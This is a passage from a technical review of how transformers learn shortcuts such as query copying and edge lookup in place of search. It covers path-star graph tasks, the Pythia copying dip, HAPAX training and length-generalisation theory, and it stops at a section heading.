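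The cheat resembles the standard induction task, since the model finds a match for the last token and outputs its successor. The 8 also occurs in the edge 4 8, so the model has to choose the occurrence that begins an edge. This is not query copying, because the model doesn't use the target and outputs a different token from the one it looks up. The lookup is a shortcut only because its starting point comes from the answer. Copying the target in place of the hard node would always be wrong, because they are different nodes.

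Little of the loss depends on search. Suppose, for example, that there are two arms, five nodes on each path and 100 possible node labels. A model that gives every label the same probability has a loss of $5 \ln 100 = 23.0$ nats per path. If it copies the start from the query and looks up the later edges, it only has to guess between the two arms at the hard node, so its loss is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats. That is 97 per cent lower, without any search for the right arm.

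### Guessing an arm and following it

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs for each setting: a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, a recurrent model. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs but different labels. The models fitted the training data but did no better on the test graphs than choosing an arm at random. The table gives the percentage of paths that were completely correct when each arm had five nodes, including the start.

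| Arms | Small transformer | GPT-2 large | Mamba | Random arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 20 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 10 |

To test for the cheat, they supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first node of the path. In the example, a model that is given 9 and looks up edges will continue with 1 and 3, even though the target is 7. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed the supplied arm to its end in at least 95.9 per cent of cases. With ten arms, nine in ten of the supplied nodes were wrong, so the models must have followed wrong arms too.

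This test also shows how the models predicted the last node. During training, edge lookup and copying the target both give the right last node, so the training data can't distinguish them. On the wrong arm, lookup gives 3 as the last node, while copying gives 7. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models reproduced the whole wrong arm, including the final 3, so they were using lookup for the last node too.

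Other models may copy the target. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) argues that training on graphs of a single size leads to a positional shortcut for both the start and the target, because each always appears in the same position in the query and in the answer. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) includes a wrong answer consistent with copying the target. The correct path was 67 26 51 9 72, and the model wrote 67 82 54 5 72. The three middle nodes are wrong, but the path still ends in the target. This is weak evidence because it is a single answer.

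### Reversing the path

If the model must write the path backwards, the answer in the example becomes 7 2 8 4. The first output is now the target, which the model can correctly copy from the query. It then finds each later node with one lookup of the edge that leads into the node it just wrote. Teacher forcing does no harm here, because the model can start from the correct node at test time as well.

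In Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments, reversal raised accuracy above 96 per cent in 13 of 15 combinations of model and graph. The two exceptions were models trained from scratch on graphs with 20 arms.

Frydenlund repeated the comparison in 2024 with a six-layer transformer, two million training graphs and two to five arms. In early trials, success on some versions of the task had varied with the random starting point, so Frydenlund trained each model 11 times and counted a run as successful if it got at least 95 per cent of paths right. Every run succeeded in the reverse direction, but none did in the forward direction, even with two arms.

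Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried to remove the cheat without changing the order. In their "teacherless" training, dummy tokens replace the true path in the input, so the model must predict every node from the graph and the query alone. This solved 5 of 18 combinations of model and graph, though Frydenlund, working from a preprint, counted 5 of 15. GPT-2 large succeeded on four graphs, with accuracies of 98 to 100 per cent, and the small transformer on one. In most of the other cases, the models couldn't fit even the training data. In a successful run with five arms, GPT-2 large learned the later nodes of the path before the earlier ones, which suggests that it worked backwards from the target.

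### Does the cheat cause the failure?

Learning the cheat may leave the model stuck in a poor solution, unable to reach the right one. To test this, both studies trained models to predict only the hard node. With no path supplied, the models had no cheat to learn, but they still failed. GPT-2 large scored 50.2 per cent with two arms and 18.9 per cent with five, and none of Frydenlund's runs succeeded. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also found the first node difficult to learn in isolation.

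Bachmann and Nagarajan claim that the cheat hinders learning indirectly, by using up supervision. Without the supplied 8, a model must learn to take one step back from the target to predict 2, and predicting 8 then takes only one more step. With the supplied 8, the model learns only a forward edge lookup from the same training token. That leaves the hard node as the only token from which it can learn to search.

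They also argue that one token may be too little for the model to learn from. On a path of five nodes, tracing back from the target to the hard node takes three steps, and the answer is right only if all three steps are. If the model had ten candidate operations for each step, it might have to try 1,000 combinations, and a partly correct combination would give no sign of progress. They acknowledge that this assumes the model learns each step separately. If it used the same operation for every step, it would need to try only ten.

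Frydenlund's 2025 paper gives another reason the hard node may be difficult to predict. Other researchers have shown how to rewrite parity (whether a string has an even or odd number of 1s) as a path-star task in which the model predicts only the hard node. This task must be at least as difficult as parity, which transformers learn poorly.

How the input presents the graph also matters. In the 2024 study, Frydenlund shuffled only the order of the arms, kept the edges within each arm in sequence and put the query before the graph. All runs then learned the forward task, although teacher forcing still allowed the cheat. But Frydenlund later noted that this version introduces another shortcut, because the hard node is always the same distance before the target in the list of edges.

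Results with fully shuffled edges are stronger evidence against the claim that the cheat makes the task unlearnable. Frydenlund used a transformer with an encoder, which reads the graph in both directions before the rest of the model writes the path. During training, each graph appeared with two targets so that the model could not associate incidental features of a graph with one answer. With teacher forcing, 1 of 11 runs succeeded on graphs with two arms and 3 of 11 on graphs with three. These success rates are low, but the successful models learned to find the right arm even though the cheat was available throughout training.

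### Easier versions of the same search

Frydenlund's 2025 study extended this result to decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which each position can read only earlier ones. The models had eight layers and trained on up to 100 million newly generated graphs. Standard training still failed, even on graphs with only nine nodes. Several changes made the task learnable on small graphs:

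| Change during training | Is the edge-lookup cheat still available? |
|---|---|
| hide or replace some of the supplied path nodes | only where the previous node is intact |
| make the model rank all remaining path nodes at each step | only for the next node |
| add side branches to the arm, which the answer must visit first | only where an edge joins consecutive nodes |
| let the query name any node on the arm | yes |
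| mix graphs with different path lengths | yes |

The last two rows show that preventing the cheat is unnecessary. Frydenlund argues that the model instead needs easier versions of the same search. In the example, the hard node is only one step back if the query names 2 instead of 7, and it is the query token itself if the query names 8.

Copying the query would then give the right answer on some training examples and could serve as the simplest case of the search. This is an inference from the design, since Frydenlund did not measure copying. These easy examples may prepare the model for queries one and two steps away, whereas in the location task copying removes part of the gradient towards search.

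The result depends heavily on the setup. Frydenlund generated new graphs throughout training, used only as many labels as there were nodes, and put the query before the graph. Varying the target succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs with the original task's setup, which had a fixed dataset, 100 labels and the query after the graph. An earlier attempt by another group had failed. All the methods became less reliable as the number or length of the arms increased.

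Another experiment suggests that the main difficulty is reconstructing an arm from shuffled edges, rather than choosing an arm. Frydenlund had the models first list each neighbour of the start with the node at the end of its arm. Only 4 of 80 runs went on to solve the task. The models could pick out the end nodes and the start's neighbours, but usually couldn't pair them. They failed even when they already had one end of an arm and only needed to follow the edges to the other.

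### Learning from the graph itself

In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) made the forward task learnable by including the tokens of the graph and the query in the loss, as well as the path. Frydenlund had earlier trained models only on the path, because the graph's labels are random. Most nodes occur twice in the list of edges, so their second occurrence is partly predictable, but it remains unclear why training on these extra tokens helps so much.

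With this loss, ordinary left-to-right transformers solved the task. Their accuracy rose in two jumps separated by a long plateau. Trainin and colleagues attribute the first jump to learning single edges and the second to learning the full search. If so, learning the edge lookup first doesn't prevent search from developing later, though the model may need many more examples. Trainin and colleagues used up to 50 million examples, while Bachmann and Nagarajan used 200,000.

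Diffusion models, which start with a fully masked answer and can fill in its tokens in any order, needed far fewer examples than these models. They filled in the path from the target back to the start, much like a model trained on reversed paths. This advantage disappeared when they had to predict only the hard node, so finding the full path was easier because they could use the nodes they had already filled in.

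*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* reports less consistent results. With five arms of five nodes each, some diffusion runs solved the task and others stalled. The left-to-right model stayed at chance even though its training loss had converged.

### Predicting the target as an extra answer

A model can also keep reading the true path but learn to predict more than one token ahead. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, added a training-only output that predicts the token after next. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, a model trained the ordinary way stayed at 50 per cent accuracy, while the model with the extra output reached 100 per cent with 500,000 examples.

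To check whether the extra output helps only by weakening the cheat, they replaced the arms with a binary tree. Every node on the path before the target then has two outgoing edges, so the previous node no longer determines the next. Ordinary training began to work with more data or a larger model, which supports the view that the cheat contributes to the failure. But the model with the extra output still did better in most settings, so weakening the cheat can't explain all of its advantage.

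Their theory offers another explanation, in which copying from the query helps the model learn to search. It covers paths of three nodes, such as 4 8 7, in a simplified transformer with two layers. The query gives the target before the start, so the input ends in 7 4. The model has to predict 8 as the next token and 7 as the extra one. Training proceeds in two stages:

1. The extra output reads directly from the first layer. Since 7 is always one place before the end of the input, the first layer learns to attend to the previous position. It does this throughout the input, so at the 7 in the edge 8 7 it also stores the preceding 8.
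2. The second layer learns to use the 7 retrieved from the query to find the 7 in the edge list, where it reads the stored 8.

So the second layer reads the token before the match, as in the program for reversing a string. Without the extra output, the first gradient steps push attention away from the previous position, because the hard node is never there. Ordinary training failed in this simplified model, although Bachmann and Nagarajan had expected paths of three nodes to be easy even with teacher forcing.

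The proof fixes many of the weights and trains the two layers one after the other. It also doesn't extend directly to longer paths, because on a path of five nodes, the extra answer at the hard node is the next node on the arm, which isn't in the query. But Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer trained on graphs with five arms of five nodes, so longer paths may also lead to a similar backward search.

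## Do language models show the same copying?

The shortcut in path-finding models comes from the design of the task, because researchers generate the graphs the models learn from. Language models learn from ordinary text, but they also go through a stage early in training when they prefer a word they should not repeat. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin traced this stage in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released snapshots from throughout training.

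They used full sentences from the indirect object identification task described earlier, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. The second John acts as the query token, and the first John is its match.

### A low point early in training

Dahiya and Blondin measured forced-choice accuracy, the share of prompts on which the right name scores higher than the repeated one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The Pythia model with 160 million parameters started near that level, fell to 31.7 per cent after 2,000 training steps and later rose to almost 100 per cent. The models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters fell as low as 29.3 and 36.3 per cent respectively.

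The models' general predictions kept improving during this time. The 160-million-parameter model's loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at the low point and 2.68 at step 10,000, so the problem was not visible in the overall loss.

The dip also appeared in nine more training runs of the same size, which differed in random seed, data order or initial weights. Accuracy at the low point ranged from 14.7 to 36.3 per cent, with a mean of 27.7. The original model scored 34.2 per cent on new names and sentence templates, but only 2.9 per cent on 34 hand-written sentences with more varied wording.

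However, the models rarely output the repeated name. At the low point, the 160-million-parameter model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4 per cent and the right name 1.2 per cent. Its top-scoring word was neither name on 98.67 per cent of prompts, so the copying score defined earlier, which counts only top answers, could not have exceeded 1.33 per cent.

### The second mention changes its role

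To find where the preference comes from, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the internal vectors in a few early layers at the second mention of the repeated name. The table gives the average logit difference (the right name's score minus the repeated name's) in the 160-million-parameter model.

| Vectors at the second mention | Low point | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | −0.753 | +3.790 |
| from a prompt with another name there | +0.200 | −0.333 |
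| random, with the same length | +0.167 | −0.336 |

Early in training, the second John makes the model more likely to predict John. By the end, the model uses the second John to identify which name to avoid, and its preference for Mary disappears without it. The random vectors don't encode a name, so the donor problem can't explain these results.

Random vectors at the first mention shifted the preference toward the right name by 2.15 at the low point and 2.08 at the end. At the low point, this effect was more than twice that of random vectors at the second mention, which suggests that the first John contributes heavily to the preference for the wrong name.

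In every model that Dahiya and Blondin tested, putting John in both places raised its score by less than the sum of the two separate effects. If the models also detected that a name occurs twice and raised its score further for that reason, the increase should have been larger than the sum.

### Heads that copy the name they read

Dahiya and Blondin then looked for attention heads that cause the wrong preference. In the 160-million-parameter model, they used one set of prompts to select 21 of the 144 heads and another set to test them. When they replaced these heads' outputs at the final position with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the logit difference rose by 0.80. The same procedure raised it by 0.29 in the 410-million-parameter model and by 0.38 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

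In the 160-million-parameter model, the effect was specific to the selected heads. In a separate comparison, Dahiya and Blondin built 200 control sets from heads in the same layers with similar attention and output. None raised the model's logit difference by more than 0.06, while the selected set raised it by 1.09 on the same prompts. In another model of this size, which they trained themselves, the best control set had almost as large an effect as the selected set.

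To check that these heads copy the name, Dahiya and Blondin used the test described earlier. They replaced the value vectors at the first mention with those from a prompt that had a different name there. The second mention was still John.

| Model | Change in the repeated name's score | Change in the new name's score |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −2.03 | +2.26 |
| 410 million | −0.73 | +0.75 |
| 1 billion | −0.36 | +0.42 |

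The output followed the new name in all three models, so the heads do copy the name they read.

### How this differs from query copying

Query copying would also favour John, but these models favour John through a different mechanism. They predict the next word at the final "to", several tokens after the second John. The direct path there starts from "to", so attention has to move the name to that position. In the standard induction task, the query token is already at the final position.

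The heads also take at least part of the name's identity from the first mention, since changing what they read there changed the name they supported. Pure query copying would not depend on the first mention. The test changed only the first mention, so the heads may read the second as well.

The results don't show that the heads find the first John by comparing it with the second. The heads may instead raise the score of names they attend to, which would favour a name that occurs twice. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the finding that the two mentions together have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

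### The suppressing head

The models recover as other heads learn to lower the repeated name's score. Dahiya and Blondin identified the most important of these heads at the end of training and traced it back through training. In the 160-million-parameter model, this head gave the name's second mention 0.9 per cent of its attention at the low point, 85 per cent 1,000 steps later, and 93 per cent at the end.

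They then copied the head's final weights into the model at its low point and left everything else unchanged.

| Model | Logit difference at the low point | With the mature head | Share of the total improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | −0.753 | +0.849 | 35.3% |
| 410 million | −0.702 | +1.876 | 67.9% |
| 1 billion | −0.543 | +0.984 | 40.5% |

Copying the mature weights of eight randomly chosen heads recovered at most 10.7 per cent. Multiplying the immature head's output by 16 did not bring accuracy above 50 per cent, so the head had to learn a different computation, not just a stronger version of the old one. In the 410-million-parameter model, adding eight heads that raise the correct name's score increased the recovered share to 88.1 per cent.

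Dahiya and Blondin found related changes in larger Pythia models, two GPT-2 models and OLMo-1B, but they established the full account of copying and suppression only in the three models in the table. They also did not determine why copying comes first. Suppression may become useful only once the model has something to suppress, or the order may depend on the training data.

### A dip in a lookup task

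Dahiya and Blondin found another dip in a task that more closely resembles induction. The prompt gives the capitals of two countries, one after the other, then asks for the capital of the first. The model can answer by finding the earlier mention of that country and copying the capital given there.

Forced-choice accuracy fell from 56.7 per cent at step 512 to 8.3 per cent at step 3,000, then recovered to 91.7 per cent. The wrong answer comes from the second statement, so during the dip the model usually chose the more recent fact over the queried one. This could come from a positional shortcut, but the tests for copying heads were not run on this task.

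### Three symbols and a high agreement rate

An appendix to *Copying Before Suppression* contains a test much closer to query copying. Dahiya and Blondin trained two-layer transformers on sequences of three symbols, with two kinds of example:

| Input | Right answer | Query copying gives |
|---|---|---|
| x y z (all different) | z | z |
| a b a (first and last the same) | b | a |

They describe the task as a common copying rule with a rarer exception, but it can also be described in the terms of the standard induction task. In the sequence a b a, the last symbol is the query token, the first is its match, and b is the successor. In the sequence x y z there is no match, and the right answer is the query token, as in Yang and colleagues' convention. Sequences like a b a made up 90, 95 or 98 per cent of the examples, so these are the agreement rates.

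With 50 equally common symbols and an agreement rate of 95 per cent, the best predictor that uses only the query token lowers the loss from 3.91 to 0.39 nats, by the same calculation as for the location task. Query copying thus removes about 90 per cent of the loss without comparing any symbols.

In all ten runs, accuracy on the a b a examples fell below chance at some point in training. Chance is 1 or 2 per cent, because the models choose among 100 or 50 symbols. At that point the models almost never gave the successor, but the dip doesn't show that they gave the query token instead.

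A second measurement supports that explanation. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the last a with an unrelated symbol and measured the change in b's score relative to a's. This relative score should rise if the model copies the query token, because the edit removes the a it would copy, and fall if the model relies on the repetition to choose b. In nine of the ten runs, the effect switched from clearly positive to clearly negative between consecutive checkpoints.

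This experiment comes closest to directly demonstrating query copying in an induction-style task. It is also consistent with the earlier argument that a few separating inputs can keep training from stopping at the shortcut. But the match is always first and the successor always second, so a model only has to check whether the first and last symbols are equal and then read the middle one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models learned to search for a match wherever it occurs. It also doesn't establish which internal mechanism they used to copy.

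### How often the name task appears in training

The amount of task data mattered in a larger experiment, in which Dahiya and Blondin trained eight-layer transformers on Wikipedia articles and replaced some sequences with sentences from the name task.

| Share of task sentences | Final accuracy, new names | Final accuracy, names from training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.3% | 21.7% |
| 5% | 90.3% | 100% |
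| 15% | 91.0% | 100% |
| 30% | 75.7% | 100% |

Without task sentences, the model still preferred the repeated name at the end of training. Task-sentence shares of 5 and 15 per cent produced a dip followed by recovery in all three runs. The 30 per cent model learned the training names perfectly but did worse on new ones, so adding more examples did not always help.

### Training without a reward for repeated pairs

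Copying from earlier text often helps language models, because phrases recur. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method called HAPAX to see what models learn without this incentive. HAPAX ignores the loss on a token if the pair formed by that token and the one before it has already occurred in the text. In C A F B D A F, for instance, the loss on the last F is ignored because A F occurred earlier.

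They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with HAPAX and compared it with an ordinarily trained one. Both were trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens, but HAPAX training excluded the loss on 31.7 per cent of them. In a test on repeated sequences of random tokens, the HAPAX model's final accuracy was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's.

Having fewer training targets does not explain this drop. Şahin and colleagues trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it scored 93.5 per cent on the repetition test, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for HAPAX.

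HAPAX removes the reward for searching and also penalizes it. A token counts toward the loss only if it has never followed the preceding token earlier in the text, so it can't be the successor of an earlier match, and an induction head would always support a wrong answer. This may explain why six of the ten HAPAX heads that attended most strongly to the successor lowered the successor's score, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

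HAPAX would not prevent query copying. The first time a token directly repeats itself in a text, as in "very very", the second one still counts toward the training loss, so the model still gets some reward for repeating the current token, even though the method discourages search.

### Learning from context without copying

Şahin and colleagues also tested whether HAPAX harms forms of learning from context that don't require copying. They used 34 tasks in which the model sees five examples and must produce an answer of the same kind. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for instance, it should answer Cairo.

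Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. A repeat of the test therefore used examples in which the right answer never appeared.

| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Tasks on which HAPAX did better, among those with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| may include the right answer | 20.6% | 19.5% | 13 of 22 |
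| never include the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% | 26 of 28 |

So HAPAX kept the ability to infer a task from examples, even though it copied much less. The ordinary model's score fell by 5.5 points when the right answer was missing from the examples, which suggests that part of its original score came from copying. HAPAX's lead in the second row may overstate its ability, because a model trained against repetition has an advantage when repeating an example's answer is always wrong.

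These results weaken Olsson and colleagues' claim that induction heads account for most learning from context, at least for tasks whose answers are not in the prompt. When the answer was in the prompt, HAPAX did worse than the ordinary model on all but one of the tasks where the two differed significantly. Scores were also low, with the ordinary model averaging 4.3 per cent on the translation tasks and HAPAX 6.1 per cent. Models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

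### Copying and recall in trained models

A fully trained model can either copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from training. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) looked for an internal signal that controls this choice in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

In one example, Farahani and colleagues asked models which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on. The right answer is Antarctica, but one version of the prompt falsely places the ridge in the Americas, and the other uses the word "Americas" in an unrelated sentence about heirloom seeds. They averaged the models' internal vectors over many such prompts and subtracted the average for the false statements from the average for the unrelated sentences. Adding this difference to a model's vectors should favour recall, and subtracting it should favour copying.

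Both interventions worked to some extent. Subtracting three times the difference at the false answer, the subject of the question or the last token was enough to induce copying. Restoring recall took 30 times the difference, worked only at the false answer and made the model's text less fluent. Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall.

But on one set of questions, the best intervention on Gemma 2 2B produced the recalled answer in 66 per cent of cases and the copied answer in 34 per cent. Copying was easier in that it took a weaker intervention and worked in more places. The prompt also included an instruction to copy an answer from the context if it contained one, which may have made copying more likely.

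The copied word in these experiments is a candidate answer, such as Americas. A model that copied the query would instead output the subject of the question, Elkhorn Ridge. The study shows how readily trained models copy from their context, but it doesn't measure how often they repeat the query.

### Is there evidence from current models?

No 2026 study appears to directly measure how often current language models repeat the query token in a retrieval or analogy task, though several examine other kinds of copying.

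Small models that act as agents can repeat an action that has just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how a record of a failed tool call affects the probability that the model makes the same call again. For SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters, the record raised the log-probability of the whole call by 23.9 nats, or about 1.2 nats per token. Having the call in the context accounted for 21.7 nats of the increase, and marking it as a failure added the other 2.2. The model with 360 million parameters behaved similarly. Both models are far smaller than leading ones, and the text they repeat is an earlier action rather than a query.

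Worked examples can also lead models to copy. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) tested 11 open models that process images and text. Some lost accuracy almost as soon as the prompt included an example, but their answers remained well formed. The paper attributes this drop to copying from the example.

*From Copying to Composition* (2026) distinguishes this kind of copying from applying a rule by using inputs where the two give different answers. The prompt defines endings for invented words, and the model must combine them in a new way. In one case, applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Both answers contain the query's stem, "wug", so repeating the stem is correct under either strategy.

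A benchmark of Dutch word puzzles comes closer to testing whether models repeat the query. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) give a model three clues to different meanings of one word, and the model must name that word. They removed candidate puzzles whose clues contained the answer, so repeating a clue should be wrong. They treat such repetition as a separate type of error.

Overall accuracy limits how common this error can be. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.8 per cent of the puzzles at its highest reasoning setting, so it repeated a clue on at most 11.2 per cent. The best open-weight model that van Noord and Voors tested solved 39.3 per cent, so its limit is 60.7 per cent. These limits include every other kind of mistake. The puzzles also require the model to recall a word from training rather than find a match in the prompt.

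## How does a copying model behave on new inputs, and what makes it search?

On new inputs, the accuracy of query copying still equals the agreement rate, so sequence length and match position don't affect it. A tester should test four kinds of change separately, because each affects different rules.

| Change | Searching | Query copying | Positional shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| longer sequences, same agreement rate | right, if attention still picks out the match | same accuracy as before | right only if the answer keeps its place |
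| moved match | right | same accuracy as before | usually wrong |
| unseen tokens | right, if matching and output both extend to them | same accuracy, if output extends to them | same accuracy, if output extends to them |
| lower agreement rate | right | falls to the new rate | no change if the answer keeps its place |

### Longer sequences

In design B, the task with runs, a copying model trained on 20 tokens would still score 64 per cent on 2,000. In the location task with one swap, the agreement rate rises with the length of the list, so a copying model would seem to improve on longer lists if it can output the new values. With 64 values, a random sample of 200 queries would include only about six separating inputs.

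A searching model can fail a length test that a copying model passes, because longer inputs dilute its attention. In the first section, a head with a score of 5 for one position and 0 for five others gave the first position 97 per cent of its attention. If all the other positions still score 0, that share drops to 50 per cent among 150 positions and 13 per cent among 1,000. The model may still predict the right answer if the rest of the attention is spread over many different tokens, but by a smaller margin. Query copying avoids this dilution because the direct path does not use attention.

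### Short programs and length generalisation

Length generalisation means success on inputs longer than those in training. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to achieve it under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can compute the right answer at every length.
2. A simple program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, can express the computation.
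3. The training data are diverse enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs.

The conjecture is based on a toy model in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. In one task, counting from one number to another, models trained on sequences with a maximum length of 60 tokens or more counted almost perfectly up to length 150. The decompilation study found that a program for a similar task takes most of its output from the current token alone, so success on longer inputs doesn't always require looking far back.

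Query copying easily meets the first two conditions, because its program has one line and works at any length. If the agreement rate in training is 100 per cent, copying also fits all the data, and the toy model predicts that the transformer will learn it. The transformer then generalises to new lengths, but it copies the query token instead of searching for it. The third condition excludes this case when the intended task is search.

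If the agreement rate is below 100 per cent, copying doesn't fit all the data, and the conjecture predicts a longer program. But the conjecture assumes near-perfect training accuracy, so it doesn't apply to a model that has stalled at 75 per cent. Zhou and colleagues varied only the range of training lengths, as a simple stand-in for diversity. Varying that range in design B would leave the agreement rate unchanged.

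Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned part of the conjecture into a theorem. They used C-RASP, a language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition. Let $Q_a(i)$ be true if position $i$ holds token $a$, and let $P_{\sigma a}(i)$ be true if $a$ has directly followed $\sigma$ anywhere up to position $i$. The rules for predicting $a$ as the next token are then:

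$$\text{copying: } Q_a(i) \qquad\qquad \text{search: } \bigvee_{\sigma}\big[\,Q_\sigma(i) \wedge P_{\sigma a}(i)\,\big]$$

Under the search rule, $a$ has followed the current token $\sigma$ before. The rule gives a single answer if the match is unique. Neither rule's definition includes the input length, and the theorem covers both.

The theorem concerns an idealised learner that picks one of the simplest transformers among those that compute the target correctly on every input up to length $n/2$. Simplicity is measured by the size of the transformer's weights, its precision, and its number of layers and heads. If $n$ is large enough, the chosen transformer is also correct up to length $n$. Because the learner's choice must be correct on all the short separating inputs, it could never be a transformer that copies instead of searching, whereas a real model trained on data with a high agreement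 rate might learn to copy.

The theorem doesn't specify how large $n$ must be. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first bounds for models with one and two layers. For one layer, the training length that guarantees success grows with the size of the weights and the vocabulary, among other things. No method can compute such a length for every C-RASP program, according to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026).

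### First and last matches

Veitsman and colleagues applied this theory to their six retrieval tasks, using a version of C-RASP with limited position information. They proved that this version has programs for retrieving from a unique match or from the first of several matches, but not from the last of several. This holds whether the task is to retrieve the token after the match or the one before it.

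A model can mark the first occurrence of a token when it reaches it, because the token hasn't appeared before, but it can't mark the last occurrence this way because a position has no information about later tokens. The proof shows that a program that finds the last match could also tell which of two symbols came last before a filler of any length, which C-RASP can't do.

When Veitsman and colleagues prompted pretrained models, the results didn't follow the theory. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion, on strings of 10 to 50 characters, with five worked examples in most prompts. All four models were better at retrieving the successor than the predecessor in every matched pair of tasks. They also did poorly whenever the query token occurred more than once, even if the task asked for the first match.

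Fine-tuning made the results consistent. Veitsman and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model on sequences of up to 100 tokens, using 45,000 examples for each unique-match task and 100,000 for each of the others. They tested it on sequences of 101 to 200 tokens, with every match in the first half.

| Match | Does a C-RASP program exist? | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|
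| unique | yes | 100% |
| first of several | yes | 100% |
| last of several | no | lower than in training |

The gap between successor and predecessor largely disappeared. These results include only runs in which training loss reached zero, so they show how a well-trained model behaves on longer inputs but don't measure how often training succeeds.

The perfect scores rule out query copying. With a unique match, copying would score 0. With several matches, the token after the first match can be the query token itself, as in one of their examples, q50008b6v503 with query 0. If $t$ occurrences of the query token fall at random in a sequence of length $L$, the agreement rate for this task is $t/L$. For a string like this one, the rate is one third, so copying would do better than chance but score far below 100 per cent.

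The drop on the last-match tasks isn't evidence of copying either, because a model that repeated the query token would already have failed in training. A model can find matches at the lengths it was trained on but miss the right one in longer inputs.

### Repeated text

Leading language models can also fail to find the right match when the text repeats itself. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to reproduce strings exactly. For one test, the researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 tokens up to a length of 1,000 and then changed some tokens at random. The models were least accurate when most of the repetitions remained intact. The researchers attribute the errors to a shortcut in which the models find a similar stretch of text and continue from there. This is a form of search, but it becomes unreliable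 when many stretches look alike.

In the extreme case of a string of one repeated letter, query copying is almost always right. To reproduce 1,000 copies of the letter a, the model has to write the first a, repeat it 999 times and then stop, so repeating the current token is correct at 999 of the 1,001 steps. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Under Repetition* that leading models often write too many letters or stop too early on such strings.

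A pure copying rule would write too many letters, but Guo and colleagues give another explanation for this error. They prove that in some transformers with limited numerical precision, after a token has been repeated enough times, one more repeat doesn't change the next prediction. If such a model has written all the letters correctly, it then writes another instead of stopping. The proof doesn't cover the rotary position encoding common in language models, but small models with that encoding also failed on these strings.

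### Search as a shortcut

A model that searches correctly may still have learned less than the designer intended. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied transitive inference, which means concluding that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B above C. Each input listed all neighbouring pairs in a random ranking of seven images, with labels giving their order. The two-layer transformer then had to label one of these pairs again.

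The model learned to find the pair and copy its label. Previous-token and induction heads appeared at about the same time as a sudden rise in accuracy. For pairs that weren't neighbours, the prompt contained no match, and the model did no better than chance unless the pair included the top or bottom item. Those items are easier because each appears with only one neighbour and always on the same side of the comparison.

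Like query copying, this failure arose because the training data didn't distinguish between two strategies, here matching and ranking. It isn't itself query copying, because the query is a pair of images and the answer is a label. When Geerts and colleagues added distant pairs to the training queries, the model learned to rank them. Training first on linear regression, where the model infers a linear function from examples in the prompt, also led to transitive inference, this time without an induction circuit.

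### Two ways of sorting

Models can learn different algorithms even when they have the same training data and the same training score. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer and no position encodings to sort lists of 16 different numbers. All the models reached 100 per cent accuracy in training.

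When they then switched off the second attention layer, some models kept their perfect score and others fell to about 0, depending on the initial weights. The models that needed both layers sorted longer lists almost perfectly, while those that used only the first did not. In the related task of finding the smallest number, models that relied on one attention layer did better on longer lists, so the number of layers in use doesn't show which solution will generalise.

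For sorting, the difference comes from gaps between neighbouring numbers. Small gaps are rare in short random lists and become more common as the list fills more of the available range. The one-layer solutions fail on consecutive integers even when the list is short, so a tester could use short lists of consecutive integers to tell the two algorithms apart.

A length test is therefore informative when the rules disagree more often on longer inputs. This happens in sorting, but in the location task with one swap, the rules disagree less often as the list grows.

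### Tokens absent from training

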